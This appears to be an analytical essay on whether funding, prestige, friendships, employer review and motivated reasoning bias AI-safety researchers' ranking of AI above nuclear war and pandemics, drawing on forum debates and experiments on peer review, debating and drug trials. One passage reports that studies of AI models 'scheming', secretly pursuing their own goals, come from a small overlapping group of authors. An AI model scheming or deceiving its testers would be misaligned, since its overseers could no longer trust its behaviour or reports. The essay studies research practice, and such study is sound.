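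One account opens with an imagined computer science student. She joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI and the future, and decides to make a career of reducing the danger from AI. She takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends her spare time reading forum posts about how to make such models safer. She never compares AI with nuclear war or a pandemic. Researchers would have to track the members of several groups for years to find out how many people follow this path and how many join such a group and lose interest.

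Career advice can pass on a ranking of causes without anyone arguing for it. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described the 80,000 Hours job board, which lets users browse vacancies by cause area. The charity recommends causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and Ahmed recalled that it used to present AI safety as badly neglected. She thinks this is no longer true, given how much money the field now receives. If ten times as many people work on AI risk as before, the case for adding one more is as strong as it was only if the danger, or the chance of reducing it, looks ten times as great. It may be, since AI has advanced a great deal, but a student who starts from the job board will not know whether anyone has redone the calculation.

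Advisers may also have a reason to favour AI careers. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a claim that programmes that recruit effective altruists have always, to some degree, measured their success mainly by moves into AI careers, and have only become more open about it. The post objects that the programmes were meant to help people do the most good, all things considered. If a programme counts moves into AI as successes, an adviser gets credit for persuading a nuclear analyst to switch to AI, but not for persuading an AI researcher to switch to nuclear policy for equally good reasons.

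On the forums, people post research without peer review and others quickly build on it, because they think time is short. Ideas spread faster this way, but ten posts that rest on one argument can look like ten separate reasons for concern. Forecasts can spread a ranking of risks even more efficiently, because a probability is easy to repeat without the reasoning behind it. The participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, had read earlier estimates of AI risk before giving their own. Funders who offer a prize for ideas about AI safety assume the subject is important and pay people to spend time on it. Funders can also use prizes to test their assumptions, as the FTX Future Fund did with its contest for arguments that would change its mind.

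All academic fields teach newcomers that their subject matters. Ahmed and colleagues chose to study AI safety in depth rather than compare it with parallel communities, so their study can't show whether the field passes on its priorities more forcefully than virology or climate science does. But effective altruist career advice explicitly compares causes, whereas virologists seldom tell students to choose viruses over nuclear weapons. This makes the ranking easier to criticise, because the reasons are public, but may also give it more influence.

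The study came from a community with its own priorities. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix they had gathered papers about power in AI that were struggling to find a publisher. They designed a "supportive" review process in which contributors also reviewed one another's papers. According to Metcalf, earlier reviewers had complained that some papers felt too negative about the AI community. Without seeing those reviews, readers can't tell whether the reviewers were protecting their field's reputation or had spotted overstatements that the friendlier process let through.

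Ahmed is a critic of AI safety, which makes her more favourable observations persuasive. She told Overthink that most of her interviewees were "very earnest", and that some were neither effective altruists nor longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future). Others wore the movement's merchandise but said they just liked the community. Many seemed to want a place to discuss these dangers without stigma. So some people may have joined for the community and adopted the ranking later, which would be a belief effect, and others may never have adopted it.

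The money sometimes reached people who took little interest in the donor's ideas. Some of the FTX fund's grants bought computer science professors out of a semester's teaching so that they could do research. Ahmed told Hendrix that the professors saw this as an ordinary grant and did not look into the beliefs behind it. This looks like an incentive effect, or no effect at all if they had planned the same research anyway. Someone else in the movement recalled the opposite reaction during the FTX boom, when people hoping for a grant called themselves effective altruists so clumsily that everyone noticed. A survey that year asking people whether they were effective altruists would have wrongly counted them as converts.

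Ahmed has since made broader claims about AI safety's influence on the public. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that philanthropists fund journalists' positions in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. She worries that readers will mistake the views of people in AI safety for a consensus. The fraction depends on who counts as an AI safety person, and *Time* may have chosen them because they are influential. Still, readers who can't check the arguments have a reason to defer to people on such a list.

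### What AI-safety researchers have said in reply

Someone shared the study's introduction on a forum that many alignment researchers use, and the post drew three comments. Two complained that the text was hard to read, and in the third, the person who had shared it said the paper wasn't theirs.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is a more substantial response. It accepts much of the description, including Ahmed and colleagues' points that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, that a fairly small group has a large influence on policy, and that the community risks becoming a "monoculture", with too few ways of thinking to notice its own mistakes. It proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to share their materials, document their methods and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders could challenge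 their claims.

Such a code would help outsiders check whether a model really deceived its testers. It would be much less help in deciding whether AI is a greater danger than nuclear war, because it applies only after someone has chosen a research topic. A similar rule for priorities might require an organisation to publish its reasons for putting AI first and say what would change its mind.

Some people in the field would dispute that it is a monoculture. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) presents 17 interviews with AI-safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, and finds them more divided than outsiders may assume. The interviewer asked them how a catastrophe might happen, which research would do most to prevent it, and what mistakes the community had made. He also asked them to rely on their own understanding as far as possible rather than defer to others. Few surveys do this,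 and it should expose disagreements that deference would hide. But everyone interviewed already worked on AI safety, so they could disagree about how AI might destroy humanity and still agree that AI is the danger to work on. A study of priorities needs to explain that agreement.

### The warning about *Democratising Risk*

The best-documented complaint about funding comes from two insiders, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. When they released *Democratising Risk* at the end of 2021, Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

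Cremer and Kemp argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, so they think adding happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermists believe that, in at least some situations, we should choose whatever is best for the very long run.

Together these beliefs can change which dangers take priority. They cite a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save an expected ten billion future lives, more than the number of people alive today. On this reasoning, a danger with a small chance of killing everyone can outrank a likely war that would kill hundreds of millions but leave survivors who could recover.

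Cremer and Kemp think few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp accept that a minority view may be correct, but think it is risky for a field that concerns all of humanity to rely on one. They want researchers to study the ethics of extinction separately from how catastrophes happen, use established methods of risk assessment, and involve the public in decisions.

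Their evidence for the approach's dominance includes citation counts. By May 2021, two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper that offered a different framework had 24. Much of this gap reflects the age of Bostrom's papers, which date from 2002 and 2013. Per paper per year, they had about five times as many citations as the 2018 paper. That is still a large lead, although people also cite Bostrom to disagree with him.

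The argument could explain why a researcher prefers to work on extinction rather than smaller catastrophes. But someone who expects AI to kill everybody within 20 years doesn't need to care about 10¹⁶ future people to prioritise AI risk, because the eight billion people alive now are reason enough. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction, and few of them had ties to effective altruism.

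When the paper came out, Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that it was the most emotionally draining paper she or Kemp had ever written. It had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom the pair had chosen because they expected them to be sceptical. She said that many effective altruists had read it fairly and improved it, but that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish. Some people had tried to stop them, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars had told them privately that criticising effective altruism's central figures could make it impossible to get money from the movement's donors, including Open Philanthropy. "We don't know if these concerns are warranted," she added.

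One reply came from a person who disclosed that he was about to start a job at Open Philanthropy. He had worked for three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism and had heard many private conversations among the movement's leaders and large donors. He thought people were wrong to believe that Open Philanthropy had a fixed agenda on existential risk and might blacklist a whole organisation because one employee had criticised it. The Future of Humanity Institute had dozens of researchers and a steady flow of Open Philanthropy grants, and he found it inconceivable that it would lose them over a single paper. Kemp's centre did not appear in the funder's grants database, so it had no Open Philanthropy funding to lose. The commenter had spent a lot of time looking for clear proof of such wrongdoing and found none.

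His job gave him a reason to defend the funder, but Cremer largely agreed with him. She had asked the worried scholars for evidence and found their arguments unconvincing, and her own dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. Her complaint was that some effective altruists with influence over junior researchers' jobs and grants believed the funder would punish criticism, and acted on that belief. She asked how the field could prevent this even if Open Philanthropy itself behaved well.

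The critic and the funder's new employee agree on this much, so it is probably the episode's most reliable finding. There is first-hand testimony that people discouraged a paper because they feared Open Philanthropy might threaten them, but no evidence that it threatened anyone. The testimony comes from one side, because Cremer and Kemp protected the scholars' identities and the scholars have not given their own version. Some of them may also have thought the paper weak and mentioned funding as a more tactful objection.

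### How fear of a funder works without a funder's threat

Suppose the head of an institute depends on a donor for a $2 million grant and thinks there is a 5% chance that a critical paper would cost her the renewal. Her expected loss is $100,000, which is probably more than she thinks one paper is worth, so she has a reason to discourage the paper even if it would not actually affect the renewal.

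She will also find it hard to discover her mistake, because even if the 5% were correct, her staff could publish 14 critical papers without trouble about half the time (0.95¹⁴ is 0.49). Each paper she discourages also removes a chance to learn. So a donor can limit criticism for years without knowing it, and its grants database will show nothing unusual.

A funder's retaliation and a grantee's fear of it would leave different evidence. If funders retaliate, application records should show critics losing grants more often than colleagues whose work is equally good. Fear of retaliation should be visible in successive drafts, referees' private comments, and the memories of people who dropped a project. Beard and Torres suspected that scholars in the field were holding back criticism, and Cremer describes a specific case in which people urged others to hold it back.

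Researchers outside AI safety also fear funders' reactions. The climate scientists who dropped the phrase "climate change" from their grant summaries had better grounds for this fear, since the first Trump administration's hostility was public. They seem to have changed their wording more than their research, whereas the scholars in Cremer's account wanted a whole paper to disappear. In biosecurity, the funders' worries about safety kept catastrophic pandemics out of the main contest of the 2022 tournament. The funders were open about this, so no one had to guess what they wanted, and outsiders could judge whether their reason was good.

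Some of the MacArthur Foundation's last grants in nuclear policy rewarded dissent from the theory of deterrence, a dominant idea in the field. Similarly, in an early reply to Cremer's post, someone offered to fund anyone who wanted to write in-depth critiques of effective altruism or longtermism like Cremer and Kemp's. This could reassure a researcher who already has a critique in mind, but it is less likely to reassure her head of department, who would still worry about all the other grants.

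### The call for pluralism

In May 2023 Oxford's and Cambridge's institutes held a joint workshop on pluralism in existential-risk research, which led to Futerman and colleagues' *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023). Its 18 signatories don't include Cremer or Kemp, but they do include SJ Beard of the Cambridge centre, Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Florian Jehn, who led the count of the field's publications.

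The signatories disagree about ethics, evidence and even the definition of existential risk. They argue that the evidence is too sparse to justify settling on one approach, so the field should support several. They also want the power to support research spread among the community "rather than allocated by a few actors and funders". They accept that influential people would have to give up some power, that there would be more conflict, and that the field would be slower to agree on priorities.

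If the field is right to rank AI as far more dangerous than anything else, and little time remains, quick agreement on it saves lives and money spent on other risks as a hedge is mostly wasted, but if the ranking is wrong, quick agreement spreads the error. How much pluralism someone wants will therefore depend partly on how confident they already are that AI is the greatest risk.

The statement drew sharp replies on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader wanted it to name which ideas deserved more attention and which did not. Another suspected that calls for diversity were attempts to draw effective altruism into left-wing environmentalism, but Futerman rejected this suspicion. A third, who knew the Cambridge centre's internal discussions, thought its best-known critics had given outsiders the wrong impression of it. He wrote that most of the centre was indifferent to their views or disagreed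 with them to some degree, and that they crowded out quieter dissenters. Spreading money more widely would not solve this problem, because the most assertive people might still get most of the attention.

The Future of Humanity Institute co-organised this workshop less than 18 months after some people had feared that criticism would cost it money. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024, but this is no evidence that a donor retaliated. The statement sets no targets, so it is hard to tell whether the field has since become more pluralistic. Researchers could ask the 18 signatories whether they find it easier to fund unorthodox work than in 2023, and compare their answers with their grant records.

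### Jobs, friendships and grants

Cremer lost friends as well as possible funding, and in AI safety, researchers' friends and funders overlap. Transformer published *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* soon after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in late 2025. The article describes researchers and funders who live and work in the same few buildings in a few cities. METR, which tests AI companies' systems, began as part of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder used to work at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. METR has also hired former staff of Coefficient, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. A typical AI-safety researcher in the San Francisco area has close friends, colleagues and sometimes partners at the companies whose products she studies.

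People interviewed by Transformer generally thought that researchers handled these ties in good faith. Similar ties exist in academia, where some researchers marry each other. The ties are also useful for vetting people. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting a team, said that he would have to vet a stranger, whereas taking on someone he knew was much easier. Grantmakers face the same problem when they have more applications than they have time to assess.

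When a researcher's colleagues are also her friends, the main effect on her ranking of the risks is probably that she has more to lose by changing her mind. Someone who works on AI safety, lives with people who do, and comes to believe that nuclear war is the greater danger may have to give up both her job and much of her social life. She might also sincerely never come to believe it, because almost everyone she talks to can answer her doubts about AI risk, while nobody mentions the latest research on nuclear winter. Her friends' influence would be hard to separate from her funder's, and it would remain if her grant were cut.

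The article also quotes a group of researchers who study claims that AI systems "scheme", meaning that they secretly pursue their own goals. The researchers note that most of the papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. They think most of these authors are genuinely concerned, and that this concern may lead them to read too much into a model's odd behaviour. Such concern can bias research even if the researcher stands to gain nothing.

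Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, has published a long criticism of the community Coefficient funds. Coefficient had earlier funded a review that recommended more research on other risks. These cases count against the idea that Coefficient suppresses criticism. They are weaker evidence about whether fear of the funder deters criticism, since nobody can count the articles that nervous editors never commissioned.

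A reader of Transformer commented that people who can't pay for their own research have to fit their vision to one that appeals to somebody willing to fund their lives. Sometimes, the reader wrote, they find a group that already shares their vision, but a larger funder with its own agenda often funds the group. This is one anonymous comment, but it describes a common situation in all grant-funded research, where applicants write proposals with the panel in mind.

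### What companies let their researchers publish

Researchers inside AI companies need their employer's approval to publish. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity because he feared for his career, told Transformer that the company's review process was an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who looked for unflattering implications. He said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and that the review process affected which projects people were willing to start, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company won't release. A former researcher at the company said that a claim about how good AI would be faced "a much, much lower bar" than one about its downsides.

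The company does review papers here, but most of the effect may still come from researchers anticipating that review. Suppose the company blocks only two of every 100 finished papers, while researchers never start 20 other projects because they expect trouble. Someone who examined the company's decisions would find a 2% rejection rate and conclude that the review hardly mattered. Delaney and colleagues' count of safety papers from three AI companies has the same problem. Where papers are missing, the count can't show whether researchers weren't interested, were afraid to do the work, or did it and the company kept it private.

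Conditions seem to have changed over time. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, but suspected that this had since become harder. According to the article, controls tightened around 2022, when companies began to turn their research into products.

These controls may not make AI seem less dangerous overall. Transformer points out that AI companies' leaders openly warn of catastrophe and then present their own safety research as the answer. A company might therefore be willing to publish work on future AI systems in general, but much less willing to publish a paper about a fault in the product it is selling. These pressures affect what employees say in public, and their private estimates of the risk may be quite different.

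### Did grantmakers' tastes drive interpretability research?

Funders may have more influence over choices within AI safety than over the choice between AI and nuclear war, because a researcher can change methods much more easily than subjects. The best-known allegation concerns mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers", as quoted by Transformer.

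Hendrycks knows the field well, but he also directs an organisation with its own research priorities, and his remark is an opinion about other people's motives. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics in a neighbouring field, are better placed to comment. They wrote in 2024 that demand for supervisors had pushed some language researchers towards interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The tone is playful, but they are describing how incentives affected their own colleagues, and they gain little by admitting it.

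The surge has other explanations. Interpretability attracts people who enjoy puzzles, and unlike some safety research it doesn't always require a company's largest models. Many people also believed it would work. In the same week as the article, Google DeepMind said it was pulling back from some of its interpretability research. The company doesn't depend on philanthropic grants, so it could do so without worrying about grantmakers. Hendrycks's explanation would look stronger if groups with grants from Anthropic's circle kept going for years while companies and universities with independent money moved on. If they all changed course together, the research results would be the more likely cause.

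### From fringe to fashionable

AI safety's past standing in universities counts against the idea that people first took up the subject for status, since it was a poor way for a young computer scientist to earn her professors' respect. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research and the people worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Saphra compared the feeling to being suspicious of somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion".

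These are recollections, and people who took up a successful idea early may exaggerate how isolated they were. Not everyone lost out, either, because some people gained respect or resources outside universities. A student whom professors thought eccentric could be admired on the forums, where Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings had a large following. In the early 2010s, DeepMind offered some people interested in alignment more resources, research time and prestige than a university could.

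The field's low standing in universities may also help explain why a few donors came to dominate its funding. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, which leaves most organisations in the field dependent on philanthropists who already worry about AI. If academics had respected the subject earlier, the field might have had more public grants, a wider range of reviewers, and less reason to care about any single donor's opinion.

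Students now see AI safety very differently, and Saphra calls it a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, the training programme that Coefficient helped to start, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Getting in now signals ability to people who know nothing about alignment, as getting into a famous university does.

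The attraction of status can therefore explain much of the field's recent growth even if it explains little about how the field began. Suppose students' worry about AI is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a student enters AI safety if her worry plus the standing she gains or loses by entering exceeds 8. If entering lowers her standing by one point, only students with a worry above 9 enter. They are a tenth of all students, and their average worry is 9.5. If entering raises her standing by four points, everyone with a worry above 4 enters. They are six-tenths of all students, and their average worry is 7. Five out of every six of these entrants would have stayed out if entering had lowered their standing by a point, even though their view of the danger is the same in both cases.

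Rising worry could fill the field just as fast. If the work still lowered a student's standing by one point but every student's worry had gone up by five, 60% of them would again enter, this time with an average worry of 12. The numbers are invented, but the two explanations lead to opposite predictions. Each new group of entrants should be less worried on average than the early ones if status drew them in, and more worried if ChatGPT and its successors frightened them into the field. Both have probably happened. Pay matters as well, since a typical doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

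MATS could test this with its own records if it has asked applicants similar questions over the years. It would need to compare all applicants, because mentors help select the people it accepts and may prefer candidates as worried as themselves. Applicants know this and may exaggerate their concern, as some people did when FTX was giving out money. MATS would get more honest answers if it sent an anonymous questionnaire after making its decisions and kept the responses from mentors and donors. It could also ask applicants which danger they would work on if all four fields offered the same salary and were equally hard to get into.

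## Experiments on prestige, self-interest and belief

Nobody appears to have run a randomised experiment on how money or prestige affects existential-risk researchers. The closest experiments studied finance scholars, computer scientists, students and competitive debaters. Because the names reviewers saw and the sides debaters defended were assigned at random, these experiments can separate cause from effect much better than interviews or citation counts. But the participants usually had minutes or weeks to form a view, and most were judging something far easier to check than the chance of human extinction.

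### The same paper under different names

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested how much an author's fame affects reviewers. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 people to review the same paper, written by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua of Chapman University. Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Each reviewer saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. They wrote 534 reports. The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reports from people who agreed to review the paper before seeing any name.

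| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

If an editor requires two independent reviewers to let the paper through, it has about a 60% chance under Smith's name and a 12% chance under Inoua's. Reviewers have some reason to trust a laureate on points they can't check, but those who saw Smith's name also rated the conclusions as better supported by the data, something they could judge from the manuscript.

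Researchers were also more willing to review the paper when they knew Smith was the author. Of those who replied, 39% accepted the invitation when it named Smith, 31% when it named nobody and 29% when it named Inoua. Those who accepted knowing that Inoua was the author judged the paper more gently, which partly offset his disadvantage. The remaining disadvantage, compared with full anonymity, was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage was significant. The experiment used one paper and one very famous author, and Smith and Inoua helped to run it, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary cases.

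*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) covered many more papers. It reports an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining, where 500 papers each went to up to four reviewers. Only half of the reviewers could see the authors' names and employers. Seeing them multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for a paper with a famous author, 1.58 for one from a top university and 2.10 for one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. If a paper had a 30% chance of a favourable review when its authorship was hidden, revealing a famous author would raise that to 41%, and revealing one of those companies would raise it to 47%. The three experimenters recommended that the conference consider hiding names, although two of them worked at Google.

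However, their reviewers chose which papers to bid for, and those who could see names bid for 22% fewer papers and mildly preferred those from top universities and companies. One group may therefore have known the papers it read better than the other did. *The role of author identities in peer review* also mentions published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

Other experiments have found less status bias. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and found that varying the author's country and university didn't make much difference. In an earlier experiment that Tomkins and colleagues describe, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly hid or showed authors' names on 1,498 papers submitted to a journal. Authors from top institutions did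 about equally well either way, but those from mid-ranked institutions did better when reviewers knew who they were. A great personal reputation may influence reviewers more than a prestigious institution does, though the conference results don't entirely fit that explanation.

Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports that hiding authors' names from reviewers reduced prestige bias less than the researchers had hoped, and that reviewers of the same paper then disagreed more. One explanation is that reviewers who can see names agree partly because they are reacting to the same names. In that case, two specialists who both praise a famous philosopher's argument about AI risk provide less independent support for it than they seem to.

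Prestige could matter more in existential-risk research than in finance, because reviewers can check so little of an argument about the next century. They may also judge a paper from a leading AI company more favourably than the same paper from an unknown group. But a reviewer might recommend publishing an article by Bostrom without changing her own estimate of the danger. To test whether prestige also changes beliefs, researchers could give specialists the same unpublished argument for prioritising nuclear winter, under either a famous or an obscure name, and ask for their probability estimates before and after reading it. About 100 people per group was enough to show a large effect on reviews. The effect on probability estimates would probably be smaller, and the field may not have enough specialists to detect it.

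### Believing the side you are given

A famous name can change how people judge someone else's work. Experiments on self-interest test whether having a side to defend changes what people think is true.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, based an experiment on a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One person in each pair played the plaintiff, who wanted $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Both read the same file. They then guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy, and said what settlement would be fair. Some learned which side they were on before reading the file and others only afterwards.

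People who knew their side before they read the case disagreed more with their opponents. The effect was 0.93 standard deviations for guesses about the judge's decision and 1.09 for views of a fair settlement, according to a review of such experiments in Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), *Self-Persuasion*. Effects this large would put the average pair who knew their sides beforehand further apart than more than four-fifths of the pairs who did not. But the original sample was only 94, and a replication by Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, found effects of 0.39 and 0.65, on average about half as large.

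Participants stood to gain from guessing the judge's decision correctly, so they had no reason to exaggerate to the experimenters. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, trace the bias to selective evaluation of information. A plaintiff who reads that the driver was speeding treats this as central to the case, while a defendant treats it as a detail. It matters whether people learn their side before or after they read the evidence. A student who reads about AI, pandemics and nuclear war before choosing a career resembles the participants who learned their side late. One who takes a job in AI safety and then reads about nuclear winter resembles those who knew it from the start, even if she reads carefully.

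These participants were students playing a part, whereas Schwardmann and colleagues studied people who choose to argue in public and are good at it. At four international debating competitions, 473 debaters from 58 countries were randomly assigned sides on 19 motions, such as whether states should fund geoengineering aggressively instead of trying to mitigate climate change. They had 15 minutes to prepare and, just before speaking, estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. For a motion on freedom of movement in the European Union, one statement was about the share of British people who had told pollsters that the Schengen area did their country more harm than good. Debaters also estimated the chance that their side would win in the other rooms, where their own skill made no difference, and divided some money between charities. Accurate estimates could earn them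 up to €50.

Before the tournament, the two sides held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7 percentage points apart, with each side leaning towards the facts that helped its case. Their predictions of who would win in the other rooms differed by 6 points. Each gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect on charitable giving was not statistically significant before the debate, but it was afterwards. Across all three measures, the average effect was about a fifth of what laboratory studies had found. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may have picked unusually divisive topics and that journals may have favoured striking results.

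An hour of debate did not bring the two sides together. The gap in factual beliefs shrank to 5 points and the gap in confidence grew to 8, but neither change was statistically significant. The debaters had been listening, because in the online competitions they could list 25% more arguments for the other side afterwards. People can therefore understand each other's arguments and still fail to converge, even when a coin toss put them on opposite sides. This is a reason not to read too much into the forecasting tournament on existential risk, in which months of argument moved few forecasts.

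### Sincere and still self-interested

Debaters and litigants had something to gain from persuading others, and their private beliefs shifted in the direction that would help. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) argues that people deceive themselves because it helps them persuade others. A liar may look nervous, and she has to make the mental effort of keeping the truth and the lie apart. Someone who believes what she is saying avoids both problems, and others are likely to punish her less if it turns out to be false. On this theory, a researcher who must convince donors that the risk she studies is the greatest will do better if she believes it, so she may come to believe it without deciding to.

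The theory predicts that people's beliefs will shift when they expect to have to persuade someone, and that this will make them more persuasive. An experiment in Soldà (2020) found both effects. Participants took a test and were more likely to overestimate their score if they expected to have to convince others that they had done well. When they could look for feedback, they searched in a way that brought them more good news. Their extra confidence then made them more persuasive. According to the review by Schwardmann and colleagues, the sample was 600 online workers and the shift in belief was small, at about two-thirds of a question on a scale of 0 to 31, or 0.11 standard deviations.

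Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, gave people a persuasive task and measured how they handled information and how persuasive they were. Schwardmann and colleagues cite the experiment as support for the theory and as evidence that people search for material that suits their goal. Their own results provide weaker support, because debaters whose beliefs happened to match the side they drew got only slightly higher marks from the judges, and the difference could be due to chance.

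The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier criticises the theory. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* reports that he thinks overconfidence may backfire in the long run and calls the concept of self-deception "misleading", since no part of a person is deliberately fooling another part. In the rival account, the shift in belief is a by-product. People who have to argue for something look for arguments in its favour, find more of them, and forget that their search was one-sided.

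Suppose there are ten equally strong pieces of evidence about whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear war, five on each side. Each should multiply or divide the odds by 1.5, so a researcher who started at even odds and considered all ten would stay at 50%. While writing a grant proposal on AI safety, she finds all five that suggest AI is more dangerous but only three of the others. She weighs all eight honestly but treats them as a fair sample, so her odds come out at 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%.

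Debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs, 44% of the shift in confidence and 58% of the shift in giving. Debaters' failure to allow for their one-sided search might itself be motivated, and the experiment can't settle which account is right.

Which account is correct hardly matters for judging whether researchers are sincere, because on both accounts a person could sincerely hold a view that would have been different if she had a different job. The accounts do differ on how easily the bias can be corrected. If it is a by-product, a researcher should welcome evidence she missed, but if conviction helps her win grants, she has a reason to resist that evidence.

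### How a true result can favour its sponsor

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when a research sponsor has an interest in the result. The evidence is observational, because nobody randomly assigns sponsors to drug trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), an updated Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked. If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

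Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias that the standard checks for flaws in a trial cannot explain, although some of the difference in results between industry-sponsored and other trials might arise without bias if companies sponsor trials of products that already look promising. A trial can pass those checks even if its question was chosen to favour the sponsor. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) lists the framing of questions and the design of studies among the ways a sponsor can influence the outcome.

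In an invented example, a new drug helps 55 patients in 100. The best existing drug helps 60 at its full dose and 50 at half the dose, and a placebo helps 40. The new drug's manufacturer can run a large, careful trial against the placebo and report that its drug helps 15 more patients in every 100. It can run another against the half dose and report that its drug helps five more. Both results would be accurate, but they could lead a doctor who reads both papers to prescribe the worse drug.

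A sponsor can also gain from how researchers describe their results. In six of the papers that Lundh and colleagues reviewed, conclusions matched results 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in other studies. Someone who read only the conclusions would get a more favourable view than the data justified.

Someone comparing existential risks has even more freedom to choose the question, because nobody can insist on a particular comparison as a drug regulator can. Suppose that $1 million buys six units of safety from pandemics, five from AI and two from nuclear war. If a funder of AI safety commissions a comparison with nuclear war, an honest researcher will report that AI work buys two and a half times as much safety for the same money. The comparison will leave out pandemic work, which buys even more, because nobody asked about it. Choosing whether to count all catastrophes or only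 extinction can tilt a ranking in the same way.

Most philanthropists who fund AI safety have no product to sell, so the mechanism applies to them better than the number does. The figure of 1.27 for drug trials is a reason to ask which comparisons a donor-funded report on AI left out, and whether the funder or the researcher chose them, but it doesn't justify discounting the report by 27%. Sponsors can also influence which questions researchers study, which can add to the effect of selection by sponsors.

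### Years without a verdict

Unlike the people in these experiments, existential-risk researchers choose their side and stay on it for years. Because the experimenters assigned people to sides, their results show how a role affects a person's beliefs. The gap in beliefs between the sides would have been larger if worried people had chosen the worried side.

The effect of a single assignment looks too small to explain much of the disagreement about AI. A gap of 7 points between debaters means that each side moved about 3.5 points from a neutral person's view. Moving from 50% to 53.5% multiplies the odds by 1.15. If the same multiplier applied to tiny probabilities, it would raise the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI from 0.38% to 0.44%. It would take about 15 such shifts in a row to reach the AI experts' median of 3%.

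Nobody knows whether the effects of arguing for a position would accumulate. In the online competitions, debaters answered the factual questions again on the second day, and the effect was still 80% as large as straight after the debates. Schwardmann and colleagues couldn't contact the debaters after the tournament. Someone who writes a grant proposal every year, gives talks and answers sceptics has far more occasions to persuade herself than a debater does, but the later ones may add little if she has already found all the arguments on her side.

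Debating also has a built-in correction, because debaters keep changing sides. Left-leaning and right-leaning debaters were 4.6 points apart before the debates on facts that suited their politics, but only 1.4 points apart afterwards, perhaps because many had just argued against their own leanings. Researchers rarely have to do this. An AI-safety group could change that by drawing lots each month to choose who has to argue that engineered pandemics deserve the money more.

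Debaters with more than the median years of experience showed about half as much bias on factual statements as less experienced debaters, but no less bias in their confidence that their side had the stronger case. This is only a correlation, because experience was not randomly assigned. If the pattern holds for existential risk, experienced researchers would be more reliable about what a given AI model can do or how much soot a burning city produces, but no more reliable about which risk is worst. Ranking risks is more like judging which side has the stronger case, because both require an overall judgement that can't be looked up.

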